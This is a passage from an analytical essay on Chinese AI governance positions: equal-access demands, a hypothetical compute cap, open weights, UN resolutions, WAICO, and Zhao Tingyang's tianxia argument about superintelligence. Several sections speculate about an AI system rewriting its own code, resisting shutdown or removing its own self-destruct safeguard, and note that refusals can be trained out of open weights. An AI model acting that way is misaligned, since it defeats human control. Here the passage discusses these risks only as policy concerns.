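The argument supports six demands that appear again and again in Chinese texts on AI.

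| Demand | Reason | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop AI | A state that may only buy AI has a lower standing than one that may build it | Some systems may be too dangerous for anyone to build |
| Open-source sharing | Poorer states can build on free models without asking permission | Terrorists can download them too |
| Non-interference | Equals do not use AI to steer one another's politics | A government could use this to reject criticism of how it uses AI at home |
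| No exclusive groups | Everyone in danger should help write the rules | A few states with the largest models can agree faster than 193 |
| No supply-chain barriers | A right to develop AI means little without chips | No state has to sell a rival something it could use for weapons |
| No "overstretched" national security | Otherwise a state could justify any barrier as security | Nobody has agreed how far is too far |

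Chinese officials have pressed these demands since well before Xi's complaint in Shanghai about overstretched security. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned other countries against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposed drawing ideological lines, stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology, according to *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* in the Slovak magazine Trend.

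Other governments share some of the demands. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, have called for AI cooperation that respects national sovereignty and for rules that balance development and security (text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). India belongs to the group but objected to the Chinese slogan in 2020, which suggests that a government can support the demands without accepting the slogan.

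### A cap on training when one side is ahead

Suppose the largest American model took 1,000 units of computing power to train and the largest Chinese model took 100. After several frightening accidents, the two governments sign a treaty under which nobody may use more than 200 units to train a new model. Both countries keep the models they already have.

This treaty would pass all three tests. It concerns only survival and human control, it contains no doctrine, and both sides can tell that a training run of 250 units exceeds the limit of 200, provided they have agreed on how to count. Yet it treats the two countries very differently. China can double its largest training run and must then stop, while the United States keeps a model five times the size of anything China may build. Without the treaty, Chinese companies might have reached 1,000 units in three years. A Chinese negotiator could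 fairly call this a frozen inequality, because the United States keeps the lead it gained before the limit existed and everyone else must stay under the limit.

An American could answer that the United States is giving up a planned run of 10,000 units. If China had reached 1,000 by then, the gap would have been ten to one, compared with five to one under the treaty. The Chinese negotiator might reply that China would prefer the larger gap, because it could still overtake the United States, and the treaty would remove that chance.

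The gap might also close by itself, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. If their methods improve threefold each year, a run of 200 units will do the work of 600 after one year and 1,800 after two, so a new Chinese model could overtake the old American one without breaking the treaty. But new models would then also exceed the level of danger the treaty was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 67 units after one year and 22 after two, and each cut would preserve the American advantage.

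The United States could agree to delete its model, but inspectors could hardly confirm that nobody had kept a copy, because even a very large model fits on a few portable drives. The treaty could instead set the cap at 1,000 units and let China catch up. That would be fairer, but both countries would then have a model of the size that made them afraid enough to negotiate.

A common Western reply is that countries can share the benefits of AI without sharing the capability. The American model could stay in a guarded data centre while its operators use it to design medicines and forecast floods for everyone. A doctor in Nairobi would get help with a diagnosis without anyone there needing to own the model. A similar arrangement already exists for nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. If a country's supplier fails to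 deliver, it can buy fuel for its power stations from the reserve without learning to enrich uranium, a skill that could also help it make a bomb.

This reply works better for Kenya than for China. Kenya mainly wants the diagnoses, though it also has reason to worry that a foreign supplier could raise the price or cut off the service. Yao Xu raises this risk of dependency and argues that rich and poor countries should build capacity together instead of relying on purchased equipment and short training courses. A guaranteed reserve like the one in Kazakhstan, or a data centre under international management, might ease Kenya's worry. Either would do little for China, whose leaders would also be thinking about what the American armed forces could do with a model five times larger than their own, a concern that free medical consultations would not settle.

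Sharing a model as a service can also let others copy its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires only ordinary customer access. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and the practice common, and said the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). If distillation works well, an American government may become less willing to offer the service at all.

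China accepted a lasting inequality between states when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. China's defenders can point out that the five promised in return to negotiate on disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear energy. India thought this exchange unfair, never joined, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A cap on AI training would have to offer China an exchange that it considers fairer than India considered that one, perhaps with relaxed limits on chips or a date for reviewing the cap. Rivals could therefore agree completely on the danger and still fail to sign, because even a minimal demand can affect them very unequally.

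### Weights that nobody can recall

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, and Chinese officials present this openness as a service to poorer countries. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's comparison of an open-source path led by China with an American one of export controls and exclusive groups.

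Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on Monday. By Friday people have made 40,000 copies, and a university laboratory has found that the model gives accurate advice on making a virus more contagious. The company can delete its download page but not the copies. If it had kept the weights and sold access over the internet, it could have blocked such questions for every user the same afternoon. Even if the company trained the model to refuse such questions, someone with the weights can train the refusals away, often cheaply.

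Much of the appeal of open model weights is that nobody can recall them. A health ministry in Lusaka that runs a model on its own servers need not fear that the United States or China will switch it off. Yao Xu reports that Malaysia has built a national AI system on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia can keep using those models even if it quarrels with China, although it will still need replacement chips.

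Openness and misuse prevention, both of which China asks for in the Initiative, therefore conflict. The conflict is mild for most models today but grows as models improve. An open model that writes decent essays makes a terrorist little more dangerous than access to a library would, and open weights let independent researchers find faults that a company might miss or hide.

Equal standing is also sometimes a reason not to release models openly. If a company in Hangzhou or California publishes a dangerous model, people in Lesotho share the risk though nobody consulted them. A rule that every state has a say in shared dangers would give Lesotho some say in whether the company may publish. Chinese officials apply this rule to American chip controls but have been slower to apply it to the release of models.

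China and the United States could agree that developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before publishing its weights, and may not publish them if the model fails. Published models would still be free for everyone, and the same test would apply in both countries. This rule would pass the content and separability tests, and it would pass the breach test once the two governments had agreed on the weapons test's questions and pass mark. A country with no strong models might still complain, correctly, that the most capable ones would always be withheld, but the rule would also make that country safer.

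### Two UN resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which was adopted on 21 March. More than 120 states, including China, sponsored it. China led the second, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, which was adopted on 1 July with American support.

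The American and Chinese resolutions both call for closing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it, and both present AI as a tool for development. They differ mostly in emphasis. The American text has more on safeguards and human rights, and calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law. China's mission to the UN said its resolution promoted AI that serves people, a stronger voice for developing countries, and an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment".

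The United States could support the phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment because nobody had to say what it covers. If Washington refuses an export licence for chips, a Chinese diplomat can cite the resolution and call the refusal discrimination, and an American can cite it too and reply that security controls have nothing to do with the business environment. The two consensus votes thus show that China and the United States can both endorse wider access to AI in general, but they do not settle the dispute about chips.

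That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a UN meeting that China had followed its resolution with a workshop in Shanghai for nearly 40 countries, held with the UN Secretariat. China also set up a "group of friends" of AI capacity-building, which in UN usage is an informal group of states that support a cause.

### What 794 speeches contain

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, examines how Chinese diplomats talk about AI at the UN. It uses 794 Chinese-language speeches from 2024 and 2025, collected from the website of China's UN mission, on every subject from wars to the environment. The researchers used text-analysis software to mark passages that dealt with any of seven themes, then counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme.

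| Theme | Share of all marked passages | Share of AI's overlaps with other themes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 32.7% | 40.0% |
| Society | 22.9% | 8.7% |
| Security, including military matters | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Governance | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| AI | 3.8% | – |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Chinese diplomats linked AI with development 165 times and with security 54 times. They linked it with Western hegemony only seven times, or eight counting mentions of the United States.

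That very low figure probably understates the criticism. Chinese speakers attacked American policy without naming it when they opposed "small circles" and "decoupling". In one speech quoted in the study, the speaker objects to a few countries imposing their rules on everyone else. The study also gives two figures for the hegemony theme, 196 passages in the text and 232 in the table, but neither would change the overall picture.

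The study cannot show how often diplomats mentioned loss of control, because it has no separate category for AI that escapes human direction. Its security theme combines military matters with everything else that *anquan* can mean, so passages about autonomous weapons and stolen passwords could be counted together.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also looked for omissions and found no discussion of China's own use of AI for surveillance, how to enforce the principles China proposes, intellectual property, the power of private companies or the movement of data across borders. They conclude that China is deliberately ambiguous so that it can gain support from many countries while avoiding precise obligations.

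The gaps in the speeches are informative, but the motive for them is harder to establish. Few governments discuss their own surveillance in a UN speech, and the study has no American or European speeches for comparison. Consensus among 193 states also usually requires vague principles. The omission of enforcement matters most here, because it means two years of speeches did little to help the Chinese proposals pass the breach test.

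### What WAICO's members have agreed to

WAICO, the AI cooperation organization that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, gives the equal-access argument an institution. Xi promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). For a year no country publicly announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

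The founders were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, along with ten African countries, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, and eleven more from Asia, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight others soon followed. Five of them, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The other three, Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, appear in the full list of 37 in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States, India, Japan and every member of the European Union are absent from the list.

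According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO's purposes under Article 2 of its agreement are to develop AI that is available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for it, narrow the gap in access, and address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 lists functions such as matching countries that need technology with countries that supply it, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. It also limits the organization to civilian AI, so WAICO cannot take up human control of weapons, the part of AI safety where China and the United States are closest.

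The agreement includes safety as an aim, but in the provisions that Magliveras describes, no member has to report an accident, admit an inspector, test a model or limit what its companies build. He singles out the continuing obligation to pay an annual contribution, which the organization will calculate using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice.

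Every member sits on the Council, which makes the decisions. It seeks consensus, and if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of them could pass a decision if all voted. Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20. China has one vote, as Lesotho does. This is a fairly pure form of sovereign equality, and China could in principle lose a vote in its own organization, though members that depend on Chinese technology may not often want to defeat it.

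The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that the organization might begin work with three members, a quorum of two and decisions by a single vote, although one vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained. He also thinks WAICO could later issue binding rules without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would find those rules hard to ignore.

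His suggestion is speculative, but institutions can take on safety work after they begin. The IAEA started in 1957 with a large programme to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Its inspectors gained much wider duties only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted other countries inspected. WAICO includes only one of today's two leading AI powers, China. Its other members mostly have weaker AI industries, so they have more interest in getting technology from China than in inspecting Chinese laboratories.

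China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as following the purposes of the UN Charter and the same Belt and Road slogan that appears in the Initiative. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, also sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road. It lists WAICO's three priorities as building capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards. A Kenyan official might answer that Kenya already uses American standards it had no part in writing, and that a second supplier improves its bargaining position.

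Membership is open to every state, so WAICO is not the kind of exclusive group that China condemns. But a state can join without any safety rules of its own and does not have to adopt any afterwards. The equal-access argument supports this, because a poor country cannot meet strict conditions before it has received help. Someone who mainly fears a runaway AI system would want conditions at least for the members that train the most powerful models, which at present would include China.

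### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for frontier AI to develop more slowly. It also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Like the imaginary cap on training, his proposal would also deny the side that is behind the means to catch up.

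Guo Jiakun responded for the Foreign Ministry two days later, saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that looked like concern for global security but was full of provisions to contain China.

Guo did not say that AI should keep advancing at its present speed, or that China would slow down if the chip restrictions ended. The next day, he called for safeguards against AI getting out of control. His two answers are compatible, since a government can fear runaway AI and also suspect that a rival is exploiting the fear. But they leave it unclear how much China would slow down, and in exchange for what.

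An American supporter of the restrictions could say that they make a slowdown possible, because a country can spend a year on safety only if its rivals are far behind. Each side would then be asking the other to go first, since Washington would want to secure its lead before slowing down and Beijing would want the barriers lifted before cooperating. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, described the difficulty from Beijing's side by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to advanced computing.

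President Trump made the American case harder to make the day before Guo spoke, when he played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that at least some Americans want the lead for its own sake.

Washington could find out how much of Beijing's objection concerns chips by offering a slowdown that binds both countries equally, with some chip sales restored in exchange for inspections of each country's largest data centres. Beijing might well refuse the inspections on grounds of sovereignty. Chinese officials would then find it harder to blame the failure on American barriers, and Americans would learn that sovereignty is the larger obstacle. If Beijing accepted, both governments would have to justify the foreign inspections to their own militaries.

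## Tianxia and superintelligence in Zhao Tingyang's philosophy

Washington and Beijing each want the other to move first, and no political authority above them can make both move together. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued since 2003 that the world needs such an authority. He takes the idea from *tianxia*, "all under heaven", and has applied it to AI since 2018. He writes about the end of humanity far more openly than Chinese officials do, and concludes that preventing it will require a new world order.

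### How 70,000 people came to govern a million

Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, traced tianxia to a problem the Zhou faced about 3,000 years ago, when their small tribe defeated the Shang, who had led an alliance of tribes for centuries. Zhao puts the Zhou at fewer than 70,000 people and the Shang at more than a million, at a time when China had about 1,000 tribes. The Zhou were too few to hold the others down by force, so they needed an order that stronger tribes would prefer to rebellion.

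Their solution, in Zhao's account, was a network of largely self-governing states around a royal government. The states kept their own economies, customs and values. They contributed to common needs such as flood control and disaster relief, and people could move and work wherever they liked. The royal government settled disputes, decided whether a state was legitimate, and sent armies against states that broke the common law. If the king betrayed justice, the states had a right to overthrow him.

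The Zhou also limited the king's strength. For every six divisions in the royal army, a large state could have three, a medium one two and a small one one. Three large states together could therefore outnumber the king. Zhao admires this arrangement because it kept the centre from becoming oppressive, but he also blames it for the collapse, because the king was too weak to restrain ambitious states. In 221 BC the ruler of one of them, Qin, completed his conquest of the others and founded an empire.

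Zhao concludes from this history that political thinking should begin with the whole world and treat states as parts of it, because a state cannot stay orderly for long in a disordered world. He also takes from the Zhou the principle of "no outside" (*wuwai*, 无外), under which the system includes every people and treats nobody as a foreigner or a pagan. He illustrates it with an old story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not mind, because another man of Jing had found it. Confucius thought he should have left out Jing and said only that one man lost a bow and another found it. Applied to chip designs, this principle would remove the reason for American export controls.

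Zhao thinks no institution today meets this standard. He calls the UN "an agora without a polis", a public square with no city around it, because governments use it to bargain over national interests and nothing stands above them.

### Relational rationality and Confucian improvement

In November 2019 philosophers met at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of Zhao's main book on tianxia. *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues) contains the philosophers' objections and Zhao's replies. Zhao opened the meeting by reducing the theory to three "constitutional" concepts. One is the internalization of the world, which puts the "no outside" principle into practice. Once every country belongs to a single system, nobody can shift harm onto outsiders, the way a factory does when its smoke drifts across a border.

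Another is relational rationality, a way of making decisions that puts reducing mutual hostility before maximizing one's own gain. For example, two countries share a river, and the upstream one could build a dam that would give it cheap electricity but leave farms downstream dry. If it thinks only of its own gain, it builds the dam as soon as it is strong enough to get away with it. Under relational rationality, it first looks for the arrangement that would give the two countries the least reason to fight, then works out how much electricity it can generate within that arrangement. Zhao wants relational rationality to supplement ordinary self-interest, not replace it.

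Zhao derives relational rationality from survival. He argued in Berlin that whoever exists wants to go on existing, and that nobody exists alone. A sensible person will therefore first make sure that people are safe from one another. This step holds only if others can do some harm, because a sufficiently strong party could secure its own survival by dominating everyone else.

Zhao came close to conceding this when he told the meeting that morality exists only where everyone is weak. He called human weakness "ontological luck", meaning luck in the basic conditions of existence, because it forces people to develop civilization and reason. A superintelligence would be the first party on Earth without that weakness, so it would lack the usual reason to treat others decently. Zhao did not apply the remark to AI, but it explains why someone with his ethics would fear such a machine.

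The remaining concept is Confucian improvement, in which one party gains if and only if every party gains. Zhao named it after a saying of Confucius, which he translates as "to be established iff [if and only if] let others established". He presents it as an advance on Pareto improvement, which in economics is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

The table starts with two people who have 3 units of wellbeing each, written (3,3).

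| New result | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,3) | Yes | No | The first person gains and the second gains nothing |
| (5,4) | Yes | Yes | Both gain |
| (8,2) | No | No | The second person loses, although the total rises most |

Economists call changes like the one to (5,4), in which everybody gains, strict or strong Pareto improvements. Zhao adds that the gains should be linked, through institutions under which nobody can get ahead alone. A fishing crew that divides every catch in fixed shares works this way, because the captain cannot earn more unless the deckhands do too.

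Avoiding extinction fits this pattern unusually well, because no one can be saved from a runaway AI system that would kill everyone unless all are. Governments therefore already have a self-interested reason to prevent it, even without the Confucian principle. The principle matters when one side can still hope to win, as when a government believes that a risky system has a 95 per cent chance of making it the most powerful state in history.

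### Zhao's argument about AI

Zhao applied the theory to AI in a 2018 essay. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced a translation of it to English readers. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of superintelligent AI widely known. Zhao described four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people becoming estranged from one another, and AI weapons. He regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and named three conditions for safety. Energy must be so abundant that humans and the machine do not compete for resources, every superintelligent system must carry a device that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming, and the world must have a tianxia system.

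He developed the argument in a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao thinks that present AI systems cannot endanger human existence in this way, because they only carry out procedures and cannot reflect on themselves. The danger begins with a machine that has self-awareness and free will. It could rewrite its own programs, and even society's rules, to suit its own needs. It might also invent a language as flexible as human language and use it to redefine every program people had given it.

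Zhao therefore believes that developers should not build any AI able to reflect on itself, according to *Context and Inquiry*, Song's (2021) introduction to a collection of essays by Chinese philosophers on AI. He sees a paradox in human nature, since the capacity for reason and self-reflection that produced human progress may also drive people to push technology until it destroys them. The Berggruen Institute, which organized the project, lists his contribution to the Chinese edition as *The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble*.

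Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system that becomes aware of itself could rewrite its own rules.
2. It could then act for its own ends, and humanity might not survive.
3. Abundant energy and a built-in self-destruct mechanism would reduce the danger.
4. Companies that want profit and governments that want power will not reliably hold back or install such safeguards.
5. Only a tianxia system can restrain them everywhere.
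6. Therefore humanity needs a tianxia system in order to be safe from AI.

The weak point in the first premise is self-awareness. A program could alter its own code without being self-aware, and might endanger people if it did so badly. China's cybersecurity standards committee did not mention consciousness in its warning about self-improving AI. Regulators who waited for a self-aware machine might wait too long, and they would have no agreed way of recognizing one. The rule "no system may change its own code without human approval" would do better on the breach test than "no system may become self-aware". Zhao's argument still works without self-awareness, because every step after the first premise depends on the machine rewriting its own code.

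The energy condition is the strangest part of the third premise. Plentiful electricity would remove one reason for a machine to compete with people, but the machine might still compete for land or minerals, or try to stop people from switching it off. If Zhao means the condition strictly, it is a reason not to build superintelligence until energy is practically unlimited, which could take a long time. The self-destruct mechanism is closer to what engineers discuss. It would have to sit outside the software it guards, like the independent cut-off devices that Weng Chunlu proposed, because a system that can rewrite its rules might remove the rule that would make it destroy itself.

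Zhao's first four premises require only a wish to survive and a low opinion of companies and governments, both of which any rival state could share. The argument takes on a more substantive philosophical commitment at the fifth premise, where it moves from the need for some common restraint to the need for tianxia.

The few governments with the largest data centres could instead sign a treaty that bars AI systems from changing their own code without human approval and places inspectors from each country in the others' data centres. This would restrain the companies most likely to build a dangerous system and leave the world's political structure unchanged. Zhao would probably predict that the governments would treat the treaty as another bargain over national interests and leave when it no longer suited them. He could add that a country outside the treaty might build a dangerous system.

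The strength of that reply depends on how many organizations can build a superintelligence. If only five companies can afford it, a treaty among two or three governments might be enough. If any good university could do it, the restraint would have to cover every country, and Zhao's case for a worldwide system would be much stronger.

Even then, survival would justify worldwide coverage and perhaps some power over states, but it would not by itself justify Confucian improvement. Zhao's best defence would be practical. A system that left Kenya or Brazil worse off would give them a reason to evade it, so a fair system might also be more effective. This argument is plausible and close to the official Chinese case for equal access, but it depends on how governments behave and would need testing.

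The argument also has a timing problem. When Christian Neuhäuser of the Technical University of Dortmund asked about the material conditions for tianxia, Zhao told the Berlin meeting that they include AI, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion and perhaps a global currency. So the world needs advanced AI to build the tianxia that would make the most advanced AI safe. Zhao could answer that today's systems are enough to build tianxia, but then companies would have to stop at today's level until people had created the new world order.

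Zhao has also been more hopeful about such machines than his warnings suggest. In an August 2023 interview with Hanafi, reported in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi, 2024), he said that "super AI" might one day work as an add-on to human minds and help people make less ideological decisions. He may have meant a very capable tool without a self, but he did not explain how anyone would ensure it stayed that way.

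### Equality, rights and democracy in Berlin

The philosophers in Berlin said little about AI, but several doubted that tianxia's rules were fair enough for people to accept. The rules must be that fair if tianxia is to restrain the companies and governments that build AI.

Stefan Gosepath of the Free University of Berlin objected that Confucian improvement does not guarantee equal gains or equal wellbeing. If a landlord has 90 units and a tenant has 10, a change to (95,11) is a Confucian improvement, though the gap grows from 80 to 84. A land reform that produced (60,50) would not count, because the landlord loses. Under Zhao's rule, anyone who starts with a privilege can block its removal. Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel pointed out that Pareto improvements are possible even under slavery.

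Zhao conceded that his rule cannot produce a perfectly just or equal society, but he still thought it better than the alternatives. He warned that a passion for equality in everything could bring civilization to a standstill, as physicists imagine the universe running down. That warning answers people who want everyone to have exactly the same, but it doesn't answer the tenant, who only wants enough land to live on.

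The idea of a Confucian improvement is hard to apply to AI because the result depends on the baseline. A halt to frontier development would qualify when compared with a catastrophe, since everyone would be better off. Compared with the present, however, the leading company would lose most of its expected profits and the country in second place would lose its chance of catching up, so the halt would not qualify. Luise Müller of the Dresden University of Technology asked Zhao how he would define the baseline. He answered with the metaphysical argument about existing together and acknowledged that it did not yield a practical strategy.

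Müller also asked what would keep people cooperating. She mentioned Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but only a group can bring down a deer. Everyone does best if they all hunt the deer, but a hunter who suspects that the others will chase hares should chase hares too. She asked whether Zhao needed a central authority to punish defectors. He replied that stable rules come either from long-established custom or from a powerful authority. He did not trust political authority, because it could turn into dictatorship, and he did not trust the public either. He joked that he would worry himself to death if he were a politician who had to build a good society.

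That leaves a serious gap in the fifth premise of his AI argument. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a self-improving system is like the doubtful hunter, and Zhao gives it no particular reason to trust the rival.

Neuhäuser asked which rights every person would have in a tianxia system. Zhao proposed "prepaid human rights", under which everyone receives all human rights at birth and anyone who violates another person's right forfeits the corresponding right. Courts already do something similar when they imprison a kidnapper. But Zhao did not specify who would decide that a person had forfeited a right, or whether the person could appeal. A government that dislikes a journalist could claim that her articles violated the rights of others, and use that claim to justify silencing her.

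Neuhäuser's question about companies is the most difficult one for the AI argument. He said that over two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economic units are corporations, which exist to compete for private gain, and asked whether tianxia would abolish or control them. Zhao called this an especially important question and admitted that he had done little research on companies. Yet his case for tianxia as a safeguard depends on its ability to restrain capital, and companies build most of the leading AI models.

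Zhao would replace present-day democracy with what he calls "smart democracy". In the version he described to Hanafi, each person has one vote for an option and one against, and an option's score is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. An option with 51 per cent in favour and 31 per cent against scores 20, and loses to one with 41 per cent in favour and 11 per cent against, which scores 30. The people decide what is desirable, and a committee of scientists then approves or rejects their choice according to whether it is feasible. In Berlin he had proposed two committees, one of scientists and one of scholars in the humanities.

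Applied to AI, this could slow dangerous development. Voters might want a self-improving system because a company has promised that it will cure cancer, and the committee could refuse because nobody knows how to stop the system. Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts. Zhao suggested choosing people with established reputations, such as winners of major scientific prizes. Prize-winning AI researchers often work for the companies the committee would have to restrain, or own shares in them. Zhao said there are ways to cut off secret financial links, but the links in AI are mostly public.

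Pfannkuche also found Zhao's account of legitimacy circular. Rules would be legitimate if everyone agreed to them, but that is impossible, and a majority may choose badly, so Zhao appeals to *minxin* (民心), the "hearts of the people". But *minxin* turns out to mean whatever is good for everyone and would therefore win everyone's acceptance, which leads back to unanimous agreement. Zhao admitted the circle and said that few philosophical theories avoid one. That may be true, but an official with the power to close a laboratory in another country needs a better justification for that power.

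### A new hegemony?

Critics have also asked who would be at the centre of tianxia. William Callahan, a British-based scholar of Chinese politics, argued in *International Studies Review* in 2008 that Zhao's tianxia would replace Western hegemony with another hegemony. In his reading, Zhao updates imperial China's hierarchical rule for the twenty-first century and puts order above freedom and elite rule above democracy. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel raised a related suspicion in Berlin, that Zhao's book implied China should become the core of a new tianxia.

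Zhao effectively rejected this reading in his replies to several speakers in Berlin. He said that one of his aims was to remove hierarchy and the dominance of a centre from the old theory. He added that tianxia comes from Chinese philosophy but China cannot own it, and that someone from Liechtenstein or Brazil might just as well have proposed it. When Hanafi asked how China measures up today, Zhao was not sure that it could count as a model of tianxia.

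Zhao's earlier writing gives Callahan some support. In the 2009 paper, Zhao described good government as passing down from the world to states and then to families. He also praised the Confucian principle of running a state, and even the world, as one runs a family, and most families have a head. Gosepath made the same point about Confucian ethics, in which the father knows what is best for the household and the ruler what is best for the people. Zhao agreed that this hierarchy is a serious fault, and his later statements reject it more clearly than his earlier ones.

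Even a tianxia without a Chinese centre would need some centre to control AI. "No outside" means that nobody is excluded, but controlling AI would also require that nobody can leave, since a state that left could build superintelligence. Zhao described the ancient system as one that any nation could join. It would be much harder to show that a tianxia rests on the hearts of the people if states could not leave it.

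### What the historians say

Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticized the theory on different grounds in a 2015 essay. He saw the tianxia of Zhao and similar writers as a utopia projected onto the past. In the historical record, Ge argued, tianxia divided insiders from outsiders, Chinese from "barbarians" and the honoured from the lowly, and rulers spread it by force as well as by virtue. Sun Xiangchen, another Fudan scholar, told the Berlin meeting that tianxia was an unrealized ideal. The Western Zhou period, the only plausible example, lasted just 275 years, and later emperors used the name for something closer to despotism.

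Zhao replied to Sun that the true history of the Zhou is not very important for his theory. Historians establish what happened, he said, while philosophers develop great concepts. He described the concept of tianxia as a Zhou creation and the theory as his own invention. He also partly defended the Zhou record, arguing that the political model lasted about 800 years and continued long after the kings had lost their power.

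This is a fair defence if Zhao claims only that tianxia is a good idea, just as slavery in ancient Athens does not refute democracy. But in 2009 Zhao also wrote that the system had created a peace lasting for centuries, and he gave this as a reason to take tianxia seriously. If that peace counts as evidence that tianxia works, Ge's evidence of force and exclusion counts too. If history does not matter, Zhao wants to rely on an untried design for what may be the most dangerous technology people ever build.

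His account of the Zhou collapse is also discouraging. A centre strong enough to restrain its largest members could oppress them, but the Zhou centre was weaker and fell when they became ambitious. An AI authority facing the United States and China would have the same problem, without anything close to the Zhou's six-to-three military advantage.

Xu Jilin, a historian at East China Normal University in Shanghai, tried to rescue the idea by changing it. His "new tianxia", also set out in 2015, has no centre or hierarchy. Countries respect one another as equal sovereign states, and civilizations look for the values they share instead of adopting one civilization's values as universal. Xu was also concerned with nationalism inside China and wanted different arrangements for the mainland provinces, the border regions, and Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

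Xu's version avoids most of Callahan's criticism and would give a Vietnamese or Polish reader less to fear, but it also offers less protection against superintelligence. If states keep their sovereign equality and no centre can overrule them, the restraint in Zhao's fifth premise disappears, leaving only cooperation among willing governments. That may be the most the world can get, but a treaty could provide it without the idea of tianxia.

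### A world order above the People's Republic

Zhao can easily be read as a philosopher in the service of Chinese diplomacy. He works at a state academy, and in his 2009 paper he attacks American dominance at length but offers no comparable criticism of modern China. At the United Nations in 2015, Xi quoted a classical line about tianxia belonging to everyone just before he listed humanity's common values. Both men also reject blocs and the idea of a clash of civilizations.

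However, Zhao's view of authority contradicts the official doctrine of sovereignty and non-interference. He believes the system of sovereign states is the problem.

| Question | Zhao | Official Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the highest authority? | A world constitution and institutions above states | Equal sovereign states |
| What should the UN do? | It cannot solve the deepest conflicts, because it is not above states | Stand at the centre of global governance |
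| Who decides about dangerous AI? | A worldwide authority that can limit high-risk conduct | States, which cooperate and follow their own national conditions |
| Could AI end humanity? | Yes, if it becomes aware of itself | They speak of loss of control but not of extinction |

In Berlin Zhao softened the contrast. He would keep national governments and add a layer above them to handle global problems, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Each state would still decide its own domestic affairs. He also distinguished tianxia from a single world state and from cosmopolitanism, the view that every person is a citizen of the world.

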